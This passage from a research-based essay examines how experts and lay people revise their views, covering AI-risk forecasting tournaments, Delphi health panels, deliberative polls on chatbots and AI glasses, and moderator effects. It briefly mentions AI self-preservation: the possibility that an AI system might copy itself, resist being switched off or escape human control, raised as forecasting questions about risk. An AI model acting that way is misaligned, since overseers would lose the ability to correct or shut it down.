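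Another participant blamed the format, saying they had often changed their views in conversation but perhaps never in a written comment thread. A third often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. The participant who mentioned fading effort also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, but the one who had waited for feedback felt hardly any connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Team loyalty may have mattered in some teams, but nobody seems to have measured it.

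Karger and colleagues propose a psychological explanation for the lack of change in participants' views. They find it puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because nobody would live to see them proved wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

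The overestimates are good evidence of a blind spot. The contrast between short-term and long-term forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 even without a blind spot. Neither observation explains why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

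Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Some experts had probably built careers around the belief that these risks are serious, which could have made them less willing to change their minds.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

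By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
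| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Moving towards the other group's forecasts would have made the superforecasters more accurate on these four questions and the experts less accurate. This is some evidence that the experts were right to hold firm about the pace of AI. But all four questions are about how quickly AI systems would improve, so a few years of unexpectedly fast progress would make the more optimistic group look good on all of them at once.

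Across all the questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were about equally accurate. The institute also found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on the long-term risks. Neither group's record so far gives the other a reason to change its view on extinction. An expert who correctly expected rapid progress in mathematics has shown some understanding of AI, but could still be wrong about whether such systems will escape human control.

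The educated lay people in the institute's comparison sample were only about as accurate as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. This supports giving more weight to experienced forecasters on factual questions.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with more direct contact and a smaller group of 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts on the subject, while the 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

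The sceptics' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. In percentage points, this closed about a fifth of the gap, and nearly all of the movement came from the concerned group. But a change from 0.10 to 0.12 is as large in proportion as a change from 25 to 20. Forecasters therefore often use log odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, because a piece of evidence of a given strength moves everyone the same distance on this scale. Measured this way, the gap closed by only about 8 per cent:

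starting gap = ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75) − ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 5.81

final gap = ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) − ln(0.0012 ÷ 0.9988) ≈ 5.34

Even this small change may have had little to do with the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The project had no control group that followed the news without joining the debate. The organisers had also chosen people because their estimates were far apart, and people with extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, which alone could bring the two groups a little closer.

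The project makes it harder to attribute the tournament's result to written threads or lack of effort, because participants talked by video and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed on some large questions. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in human well-being, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent.

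Much of the remaining disagreement was about starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Counterarguments about computer chips or safety tests are unlikely to resolve a difference of four centuries.

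The participants also tried to predict what evidence would bring their views closer together. One of the most promising questions was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the disagreement between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups also found it informative whether their own peers had changed their minds. The organisers think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but they could also simply be conforming. Experts may therefore also be open to social influence, but from colleagues rather than from a facilitator or an opponent.

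### Patients and professionals in Delphi panels

The Delphi method combines judgements without a face-to-face meeting. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and sometimes their reasons, and then answer again. Health researchers often include patients as well as professionals, which allows a direct comparison of how lay people and experts revise their answers.

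In *The impact of panel composition and topic on stakeholder perspectives*, Khodyakov, Park and colleagues (2022) studied 73 professionals in maternal and child health and 70 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. They randomly assigned each participant to a panel of their own group or to a mixed one. Participants rated the seriousness of 11 health problems from 0 to 100, saw their panel's ratings, discussed them anonymously online for two weeks and then rated the problems again.

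| Panel | Ratings patients changed | Ratings professionals changed | Patients, by 10 points or more | Professionals, by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group only | 50% | 58% | 34% | 42% |
| Mixed | 59% | 53% | 41% | 34% |
| All | 53% | 56% | 37% | 39% |

Overall, the professionals revised their ratings about as often as the patients did, which counts against the idea that experts are generally less likely to change their views. The mixed panel is the fairest comparison because both groups read the same discussion. In that panel, the share of ratings changed was 6 percentage points higher among patients than among professionals, and the share changed by at least 10 was 7 percentage points higher. But the panel had only 50 people, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Khodyakov and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

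If the pattern is real, patients may have been learning from the professionals or deferring to them. The professionals may have found colleagues' arguments more relevant, or thought that patients had little to teach them about how serious a condition is. Contributions were labelled "professional" or "patient", so an experiment could test these explanations by swapping the labels. The patients were also unusually well educated for lay participants, since 61 per cent of those who stated their education had a master's degree or a doctorate.

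Both patients and professionals changed fewer ratings for the gravest outcomes, such as stillbirth, than for milder ones, such as an unplanned caesarean. Across the panels as a whole, people changed 45 per cent of ratings for the gravest outcomes and 60 per cent for the mildest. The outcome being rated made more difference than whether someone was a patient or a professional. Almost everyone already knows what they think about the death of a baby, but they can more easily reconsider how bad an unplanned operation is. In a consultation on AI, both groups would probably also change their views less on whether a chatbot may encourage suicide than on whether it may use a human name.

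Evidence is mixed on whether it matters whose opinions people see. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2015), in *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys*, randomly assigned patients and professionals to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings, shown separately. Which ratings they saw made no difference to how often or how much they changed their answers. The panellists saw each other's ratings in a questionnaire rather than discussing them for two weeks, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of arguing with the other group.

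People in such panels sometimes revise their answers for reasons they would probably stand by. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* analyses the reasons patients and professionals gave in three Delphi surveys on cancer when their rating of an outcome crossed a threshold of importance. A common reason was that they had thought about how the outcome would affect someone in a different situation. The bus driver who changes an answer after hearing about an old man living alone is also thinking about someone else's situation.

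### Should the more expert revise less?

The case for the Delphi method depends partly on which panellists change their estimates. Suppose ten panellists estimate how often a chatbot's safeguard will fail in 1,000 conversations, and the true number is 20. Three engineers who have tested it say 22 and the other seven people say 40, so the summary reports a median of 40. If the engineers keep their estimate and the others move halfway towards it after reading their reasons, the new median is 31. If the engineers adopt the majority's estimate instead, everyone agrees on 40, but the median is no closer to the true number.

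Panellists in Delphi studies tend to move toward the majority view, and how far they move depends partly on the form of the feedback. Gene Rowe and George Wright found in 1996 that panellists changed their views less when they received other people's reasons than when they received only statistics such as the median. Someone who sees only the median can learn that they are in the minority, but not that the majority's case is weak, so less movement among panellists who see reasons can be a good sign.

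The engineers in the example are right to hold firm because they have tested the safeguard, and confidence alone would not justify it. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* treats majority influence, expertise and confidence as separate influences on how people revise their judgments. Organisers seldom know the true answer at the time, so they cannot easily tell a well-informed holdout from a stubborn one. They can ask related questions with known answers and see whether the holdouts do better on them. They have no such check on a value question, such as how serious an unplanned caesarean is, and no reason to want the professionals to move less than the patients.

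### Why the interviews and the debates seem to disagree

The results of Gates's interviews and the two forecasting projects differ partly because they measured different things. Gates counted anyone who reported a change of mind about anything. The forecasting projects measured whether a group's median estimated probability of a catastrophe had moved towards the other side's. In the 2023 project, six of the 11 concerned participants (55 per cent) lowered their estimates, so by a measure like Gates's, the group that "barely moved" would have looked more persuadable than the interviewees.

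The questions also differed. A researcher can accept in an interview that a machine might resist being switched off, and still think that engineers will solve the problem long before it threatens anyone. Accepting the argument counts as a change of mind, but it might hardly alter the researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, which depends on many other steps.

Gates's interviewees were often hearing the arguments for the first time, from one well-prepared person who gave them full attention. Many of the tournament's experts had studied these risks for years, and 44 per cent had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work directly related to them. Their opponents had their own counterarguments and were paid to use them. Rahman and colleagues found that lay people abandoned fewer correct answers when they heard two opposing advisers instead of one. Experts may likewise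 be less likely to change their views when both sides are well represented, whether the change would be right or wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a critical commentary by a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, discusses the fifth round of results, published in February 2026. The surveys can record how experts' forecasts change as AI advances, but to measure the effect of a counterargument, the institute would have to show it to a random half of the panel.

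Of the researchers Gates interviewed, 41 per cent reported a change of mind, which is close to the average switching rate in Marshall's polls of the public. But those who switched in the polls abandoned a specific answer within seconds of hearing a single objection, while the researchers had up to an entire conversation to change their minds about anything.

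## Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll gives people a weekend of briefings, discussions and expert panels, which is much longer than Marshall's polls gave them to reconsider. Several of Stanford's polls on AI also surveyed control groups, so these polls provide the best available figures on how far lay views shift. They did not measure changes in the views of experts, who took part only as advisers and speakers.

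### A weekend in October 2023

Meta ran its forum on chatbots with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, and the Behavioral Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to policy. Meta chose the four countries. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people there, and about 5,500 of them said they were interested in online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and set aside 1,502 as controls. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 controls answered both surveys.

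About 9 per cent of the people YouGov interviewed took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and treat the results as valid for each country's population. Such weighting can't fully correct for differences between people who take part and people who don't.

The agenda had 38 proposals, grouped under twelve questions such as whether chatbots may discuss offensive topics. Participants joined up to four small-group discussions. Each speaker had up to 45 seconds before the next person in the queue took over, and a group could vote to move on, according to *Beyond Polarization*, which uses data from this forum and two others on the same platform.

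This is a milder challenge than an interviewer's counterargument. Participants hear objections to a proposal, but nobody has to ask them to defend their answers, and 45 seconds leaves little time to press anyone.

### What moved and what did not

The table gives shifts on a scale from 0 to 10, after subtracting the change among controls. An asterisk marks a shift significant at the 5 per cent level.

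| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user is told and can delete them | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 0.30 | 1.01* | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Act as human as possible without telling the user | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
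| Act as human as possible if the user is told | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.70* | −0.30 |
| Use online activity to personalise replies | −0.16 | −0.11 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Help with human relationships only if the other person knows | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Views changed most clearly on privacy. In all four countries, support fell for chatbots that secretly use past conversations and rose for chatbots that do so openly and let users delete the record. Views on the last two proposals in the table hardly changed in any country.

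Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries and found significant shifts in 30 of the 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum did change some views. But in nearly four out of five comparisons, the weekend forum had no clear effect on the average answer. The largest shift was little more than a tenth of the scale.

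The results look considerably different when participants are compared with controls. Germans who took part lowered their rating of chatbots that act human without telling the user by 0.69 points, but German controls lowered theirs by 0.50 without any discussion. Participants in all four countries turned significantly against this proposal, but their shift was significantly larger than the controls' only in Brazil.

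Subtracting the controls' change is less reliable when the two groups start with different views, as they did in Germany. Before the forum, German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, compared with at most three in any other country. For example, participants gave an average of 3.77 to letting informed users do as they like with a chatbot, including having a romance with it, while controls gave 4.83. The participants' average then rose by 0.53, and the controls' barely changed. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean, since unusually low answers tend to be less extreme the second time.

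Chang and colleagues also ask readers to take seriously the opinions that did not change, since participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is fair if individual participants kept their views. But an average can also stay the same when people change their views in opposite directions, and there is evidence, discussed below, that many participants in these polls did.

### More optimism about AI

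After the forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all four countries, by 4.1 percentage points in Brazil, 4.6 in both Germany and the United States, and 8.8 in Spain. There are no matching figures for the controls, so it is unclear how much of the change would have happened without the forum.

The discussions are also only one possible cause of participants' optimism. Between the two surveys, the share who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points. Some apparently tried a chatbot because they were about to spend a weekend discussing one, and their optimism may have come from liking it rather than from the arguments they heard.

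Participants also came to see more problems with chatbots. The share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, and the share who agreed that chatbots raise privacy concerns rose by 9.7 points in Germany. Since participants took in the bad news along with the good, they seem to have been learning rather than just being won over.

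Later forums produced similar rises. Nearly 900 people in five countries took part in Meta's 2024 forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). The share who saw a positive impact rose by 8 to 12 points in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, but by only 1 point in South Africa. In a 2025 forum, the share rose by 9 points among Americans, from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

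Events outside the forums seem to have moved American opinion at least as much as the forums did. Before the 2023 forum, 49.8 per cent of participants saw a positive impact. Two years later a new sample started almost 12 points lower, and even after a weekend of discussion it was less positive than the first sample had been before its forum. The samples may, however, differ in ways the weighting missed.

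### Chatbot users, education and the missing experts

About 60 per cent of the participants in 2023 had used a chatbot before the forum. If familiarity makes people less likely to change their views, those who had not used one should have changed theirs more. Such a difference would be indirect evidence about experts.

Users and non-users generally moved towards each other. Before the American discussions, users were about 20 percentage points more favourable than non-users to human-like chatbots, and 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots however they like. These gaps then narrowed slightly as both groups shifted. Both groups also shifted in Germany. In Brazil the gaps narrowed mainly because non-users became more favourable, as the familiarity theory would predict.

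Some questions about offensive replies were exceptions. Brazilian non-users withdrew support for letting chatbots offend people who had been warned, so the gap with users grew. In Spain, the two groups moved slightly apart on offensive chatbots in general. Chang and colleagues do not report how far each group moved or compare that movement with that of controls who had the same experience. Many non-users had also become users by the second survey, which could narrow a gap without an argument persuading anyone.

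The results by education are no clearer. In the United States, people with only primary schooling initially supported almost every proposal less than everyone else did, and most of these gaps looked much the same after deliberation. But this group had fewer than 20 people, less than 5 per cent of the American sample, so its averages could easily move by chance. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, a conference paper by Arnesen, Tai and Serban on the same data, describes the variation in optimism gains between demographic groups as still unclear.

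In a later American forum on AI glasses, education groups differed significantly on one proposal before deliberation and on seven afterwards. On whether companies should set the rules for AI glasses at work and school, graduates' ratings rose more (from 2.93 to 4.05) than those of people who had finished only high school (from 4.77 to 5.31). This is weak evidence, because there were no controls for each group and the example is one picked from many, but it doesn't fit the simple idea that education makes people less likely to change their views.

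None of these groups consists of experts. Most of the 2023 participants used chatbots for less than an hour a day or not at all. Even after reading the briefings, only 24 per cent of the American participants correctly answered a question about the data that language models train on.

The published results include no survey of the experts on the panels, who are the obvious group to compare with the public. The polls aim to find out what the public would think if it were better informed, so the organisers treat experts as a source of information and don't need to record whether they change their minds. A survey of these experts would also measure change poorly, because one panel is very small, its members have no control group, and advisers who helped to check the briefings had seen the arguments long before the weekend.

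The lab could still survey advisers and panellists before they see the draft briefings and again after the event. Combining the answers from many polls would give it at least a rough figure for how much experts' views changed, on the same questions and scale as the public's. It would also need a comparison group of similar specialists who answer both surveys but don't take part in the event.

### Rules for glasses, agents and automated decisions

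The lab held three more polls on AI in the autumn of 2025. Meta collaborated on the one about AI glasses, a product it sells. The country reports list 319 participants in the United States and 261 in India, or 580 in all, but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* gives a total of 550. The table combines the American results with those in the Indian report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The scale again runs from 0 to 10, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

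| Statement | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always watch and decide alone what to capture | 3.1 | 2.4* | 5.7 | 4.4* |
| I should control when the AI watches and captures | 7.9 | 8.6* | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 7.0* |
| The AI assistant should decide how people use them in public | 3.0 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 5.1* |
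| There should be no rules for use in public | 4.2 | 3.2* | 4.9 | 4.1* |
| Workplaces and schools should decide about use there | 6.5 | 7.8* | 7.3 | 7.7 |

Both publics turned against glasses that start recording on their own and against having no rules. They still disagreed about who should make the rules for public places. Indians trusted the government to do it and came to trust it slightly more, while Americans preferred to leave it to individuals.

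These changes are not adjusted for the control group, which answered both surveys but is compared with the participants in the reports only before the event. The 2023 forum gives some idea of how much answers shift when people simply take a survey twice, since none of its control groups moved by more than about 0.6 points on any proposal. Answering twice might therefore explain the smaller changes in the table, but it probably doesn't fully explain the 1.3-point fall in Indian support for self-directed recording.

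The glasses poll also contains an accidental test of framing. Participants rated five statements about who should decide on the use of AI glasses in public, first for the present and then for a future in which many people wear them. Before deliberation, the average answers under the two framings differed by 0.35 points in the United States and 0.46 in India. Afterwards, they differed by 0.09 and 0.18. In India, the statement that the AI assistant should decide initially scored 6.2 for the present and 5.3 for the future. After deliberation, it scored 5.1 for both.

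The evidence is mixed on whether deliberation made people less sensitive to how a question is put. That result suggests it did, but on three statements about what the glasses may capture, participants answered for both the present and ten years ahead, and the average gap between the two answers grew from 0.06 to 0.20 points in the United States and from 0.12 to 0.29 in India. Some participants said they expected the technology to handle recording better in ten years, which is a good reason to give two different answers. We would need the controls' second answers to tell whether deliberation contributed to these changes.

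The poll on AI agents took place in November 2025 with 503 people in the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people became more open to independent agents if the user had to give final approval. This may not mean that their views changed, since their openness depended on that safeguard. Participants also preferred an agent that asks about their cultural norms to one that guesses from location or language.

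The third poll, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, was closest to actual lawmaking. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing and health care. They also discussed what developers and the businesses using these systems should be legally responsible for. The control groups had 273 and 67 members.

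The Colorado group is small, so it can reliably detect only large shifts. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as in the earlier invented example, the group's average shift would have to reach about 0.91 points to be significant, compared with about 0.45 in the national sample. Only three of the 144 shifts in Meta's 2023 forum were larger than 0.91. Finding no significant shift among the Coloradans would therefore be weak evidence that they had not been persuaded.

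### Which part of the weekend changes minds

A comparison with controls measures the combined effect of the briefings, the discussions, the panels and whatever people look up at home. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of the discussions from the rest. They held a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, on two local issues, airport expansion and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first, so halfway through, each group had discussed one issue and only prepared for the other.

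The discussions changed views only slightly on the airport, which locals had long argued about, and much more on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about. Similar people in the same setting thus shifted more on the less familiar issue, which agrees with Converse's evidence on unsettled opinions. This also suggests that discussion may change lay views on chatbots less as chatbots become ordinary, and that it might change an expert's views a good deal on an unfamiliar question.

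In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin and colleagues looked for three ways discussion might distort opinions: members of a group becoming more alike, moving towards an extreme, or moving towards the views of socially advantaged members. Across 21 deliberative polls and 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, they found none that was strong or routine. Members became very slightly more alike, but groups also tended slightly towards moderation and slightly away from the views of the advantaged.

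This is reassuring about the small groups, though Fishkin is a co-author. Participants may still have deferred to the experts on the panels. A persuasive professor addresses every group at once, so the professor's influence would appear as a general shift in opinion rather than as some members dominating their group.

*Beyond Polarization* asks whether people in these forums rethink their views individually or just drift together. It uses a measure called Kendall's tau, which compares the order of people's answers before and after. Ignoring ties, it can be written as

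tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a driver, a nurse and a teacher rate a proposal 3, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, their ratings are closer together but every pair is in the same order, so tau is 1. If they end at 6, 5 and 8, the driver now rates the proposal higher than the nurse does. Two pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, about 0.33.

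In Meta's 2023 forum, tau was lower among participants than among controls on 93 per cent of the opinion questions. In an earlier Meta forum on the metaverse, with 6,342 people in 32 countries, the figure was 97 per cent. So participants' positions relative to one another changed much more than those of controls, who only answered the questions twice, even where the average opinion did not change. Opinions consistently converged in the control groups, but among participants they sometimes converged and sometimes diverged.

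The researchers suggest that this reshuffling may reflect real reconsideration, because people who all drift towards the average keep their order. But conformity within small groups could also produce it. If the driver's group leans in favour of a proposal and the nurse's group leans against it, each can give in to their own group's majority, and the two will swap places in the full sample. Tau alone cannot distinguish this from a swap that results from weighing reasons.

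A third forum gives better evidence on how reasons affect views, because the researchers could match what people said with how their group's answers changed. In 2021, 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported a proposal, how well they justified their position and whether they added anything new. Groups tended to move towards a proposal when their members spoke in favour of it. Members who had not spoken on the subject tended to move the same way, though a little less strongly.

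The link was stronger in groups that gave better justifications. New information made no comparable difference. This suggests that people respond more to whether a speaker justifies a claim than to whether the claim is new to them. It is also some evidence against the idea that they just follow the majority in the room.

The forum had no control group, and nobody assigned groups to hear better or worse arguments. The model's justification ratings also counted examples and anecdotes as justification. An anecdote can draw attention to someone the listener had overlooked, but a vivid one can also make people forget to ask how common such cases are.

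### Who writes the briefings

Critics of deliberative polls say that whoever writes the briefings can steer the result. Comparing participants with a control group does not rule this out, because the controls don't receive the briefings. The 2025 glasses forum relied on its briefings even more than the earlier forum did, since participants could also question a chatbot that answered only from those briefings. About 57 per cent of the Americans and 85 per cent of the Indians used the chatbot.

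Fishkin answers that the method includes opposing views, through briefings that give both sides and what he called "panels of competing experts" when Stanford CDDRL announced the 2023 results. The New Haven experiment helps his case, because discussion there changed the views of people who had all prepared in the same way. But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, since participants may spend much of a discussion repeating what they read in the briefing.

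Even when the arguments are balanced, whoever chooses the proposals can limit which views the results record. In the glasses forum, participants could say that individuals, companies, governments, the AI assistant or nobody should decide how people use the glasses in public. No statement in that set proposed banning the glasses from public places. Someone who wanted a ban could support government rules in the hope that they would include one, but the results would not show that the person wanted a ban.

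The sponsors had an interest in the answers. Meta organised the 2023 forum and the one on glasses, which had the same kind of advisory committee. The reports do not name the people who drafted the briefings. After the first forum, Meta said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that its teams were reviewing the findings to help plan future work.

The six companies in the forum on agents were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the forum was meant, among other things, to "improve product market fit" and build trust with users. The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the companies, helped vet the briefings, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and academics in India. Some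 of these reviewers then sat on the expert panels, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. Neither announcement gives the companies' financial contributions. The lab's page on the Colorado proposals names no company or other sponsor.

A commercial interest does not show that anyone slanted a briefing, and some results were unfavourable to the company, which would like to record more. Participants' impressions are hard to interpret. In the glasses forum, 20 per cent of Americans and 51 per cent of Indians agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". Those who agreed may have been thinking of its prompts to consider opposing arguments, which are meant to influence a group. Indian participants also agreed with most of the other statements about the event, so some may have been inclined to agree with any statement.

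To measure the effect of the briefings, organisers could ask two teams with opposing views on AI glasses to write a complete briefing each, have the same advisers check both, and randomly assign one briefing to each small group. If support for government rules rose by half a point with both briefings, it would matter little who wrote them. If support rose with one and fell with the other, the advisers' checks would not have been enough to stop the writers from influencing the result.

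## Facilitators and expert witnesses in citizens' assemblies

Unlike a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly ends with a joint text, usually written with a facilitator's help, so anyone who wants to change it has to persuade the other members. Members also tend to spend longer with the experts, whom organisers call witnesses. The same applies to citizens' juries, which are small assemblies, often of 12 to 24 people. Luskin and colleagues found little distortion in the small groups of deliberative polls, but this may not hold where a facilitator words the conclusions and a few witnesses supply most of the facts.

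### A moderator with an opinion

In autumn 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale University voted on their coursework. They chose between three short papers and one short paper plus a long one, then between one final exam on the whole course and two exams that each covered about half of it. The majority's choice bound the whole class. Before each vote, the students discussed the options for 15 minutes in groups of four or five, with a graduate student as moderator.

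*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) describes an experiment with students who did not know they were taking part in one. Some moderators, chosen at random, followed a script favouring one option. They read out three statements supporting it, at the start, middle and end, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Neutral moderators read three statements at the same points but gave no opinion.

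With a neutral moderator, 17 per cent of students voted for the long paper. That share was about 20 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for it. With a neutral moderator, 94 per cent wanted two exams, and that share was about 20 points lower when the moderator argued for one exam. Moderators who backed an option that was already popular had a smaller and less certain effect, since they had few people left to persuade.

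The ballots were secret, so politeness probably explains little of the effect. But the scripts contained arguments as well as endorsements, and a student who heard a good reason for the long paper may have been right to vote for it. To tell whether the scripts informed the students or biased them, Spada and Vreeland would have had to let the students hear the opposite case and vote again.

The effect is also less certain than the published statistics suggest. The analysis treats the students as independent, but members of a group hear one another, so their votes are probably correlated. If the correlation within groups was 0.2, the variance of the estimate grows by this factor:

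1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 1.7

The standard error then grows by a factor of √1.7, or about 1.3. The simplest estimate of the moderators' effect on votes for the long paper was 2.50 standard errors from zero. It is now 1.92 from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. An estimate that allows for students' initial preferences moves from 3.40 standard errors from zero to 2.61 and stays significant. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

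All the participants were undergraduates, who may be easier to persuade than older people, and there was no expert group. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence on whether a biased moderator would influence lay people more than AI researchers. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment in which moderators had more influence when participants thought the moderators had more expertise. A professor who accidentally reveals an opinion while chairing a citizens' jury may therefore do more harm than a graduate student who does the same.

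Moderators outside universities are often less restrained than those at Yale. One researcher sat in on budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout at and threaten participants to get the result they wanted. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' decisions. But an experiment that compared active and passive moderators found no robust difference in participants' policy views when the moderators kept their opinions to themselves.

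### Influence without an opinion

A neutral moderator can still affect a decision through the rules of discussion. Some of the Yale groups, again chosen at random, limited speakers to a minute at a time and let nobody speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. The vote for the long paper was about 17 points higher in those groups, nearly as large an effect as having a moderator argue for it. The rules made no clear difference to the exam vote, perhaps because there were so few students in the minority for them to protect.

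Facilitators also write down what people say. If the bus driver says that people should know when they are talking to a machine, a facilitator might write "transparency" on the flip chart. Another member may take that to mean publishing the training data, and the group could end up voting for something the driver never had in mind.

Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, are unusually open about the facilitator's influence. In summer 2019 they asked 12 people in Britain to spend a day as a jury, drawing up criteria for trustworthy data-driven systems such as voice assistants and facial recognition. As facilitator, Steedman asked jurors to clarify their suggestions and chose the wording of the notes. She tried not to add any meaning, but the three researchers accept that she helped shape what the jury produced.

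Facilitators also decide which questions to ask when a discussion stalls. In *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded 51 South Korean students discussing dilemmas about household robots in groups of three. In one dilemma, a user's mother had become attached to the robot, and the group had to decide whether to allow further upgrades to its emotional abilities. The researchers scored each discussion on how far the group considered different perspectives and brought them together. Scores were higher when students argued from feelings or experience and when they admitted that something was unclear, but lower when they mostly built on one another's ideas, possibly because they had stopped looking for objections.

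This suggests "has anything like this happened to you?" may be a better probing question than "can anyone add to that?". But nobody assigned groups to talk in a particular way, and admitting uncertainty is close to what earns a high score. Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the discussions, not whether anyone's opinion changed.

### Who the witnesses are, and what they mention last

Kennedy was one of the two expert witnesses at the British jury. After the jurors had written a first list of criteria, she gave a balanced talk on five benefits and five risks of data-driven systems. The last risk was that people would defer to such systems because they look objective. Most of the questions afterwards were about that risk, and four of the six criteria the jurors then added related directly to it, including a demand that data should inform decisions but not make them.

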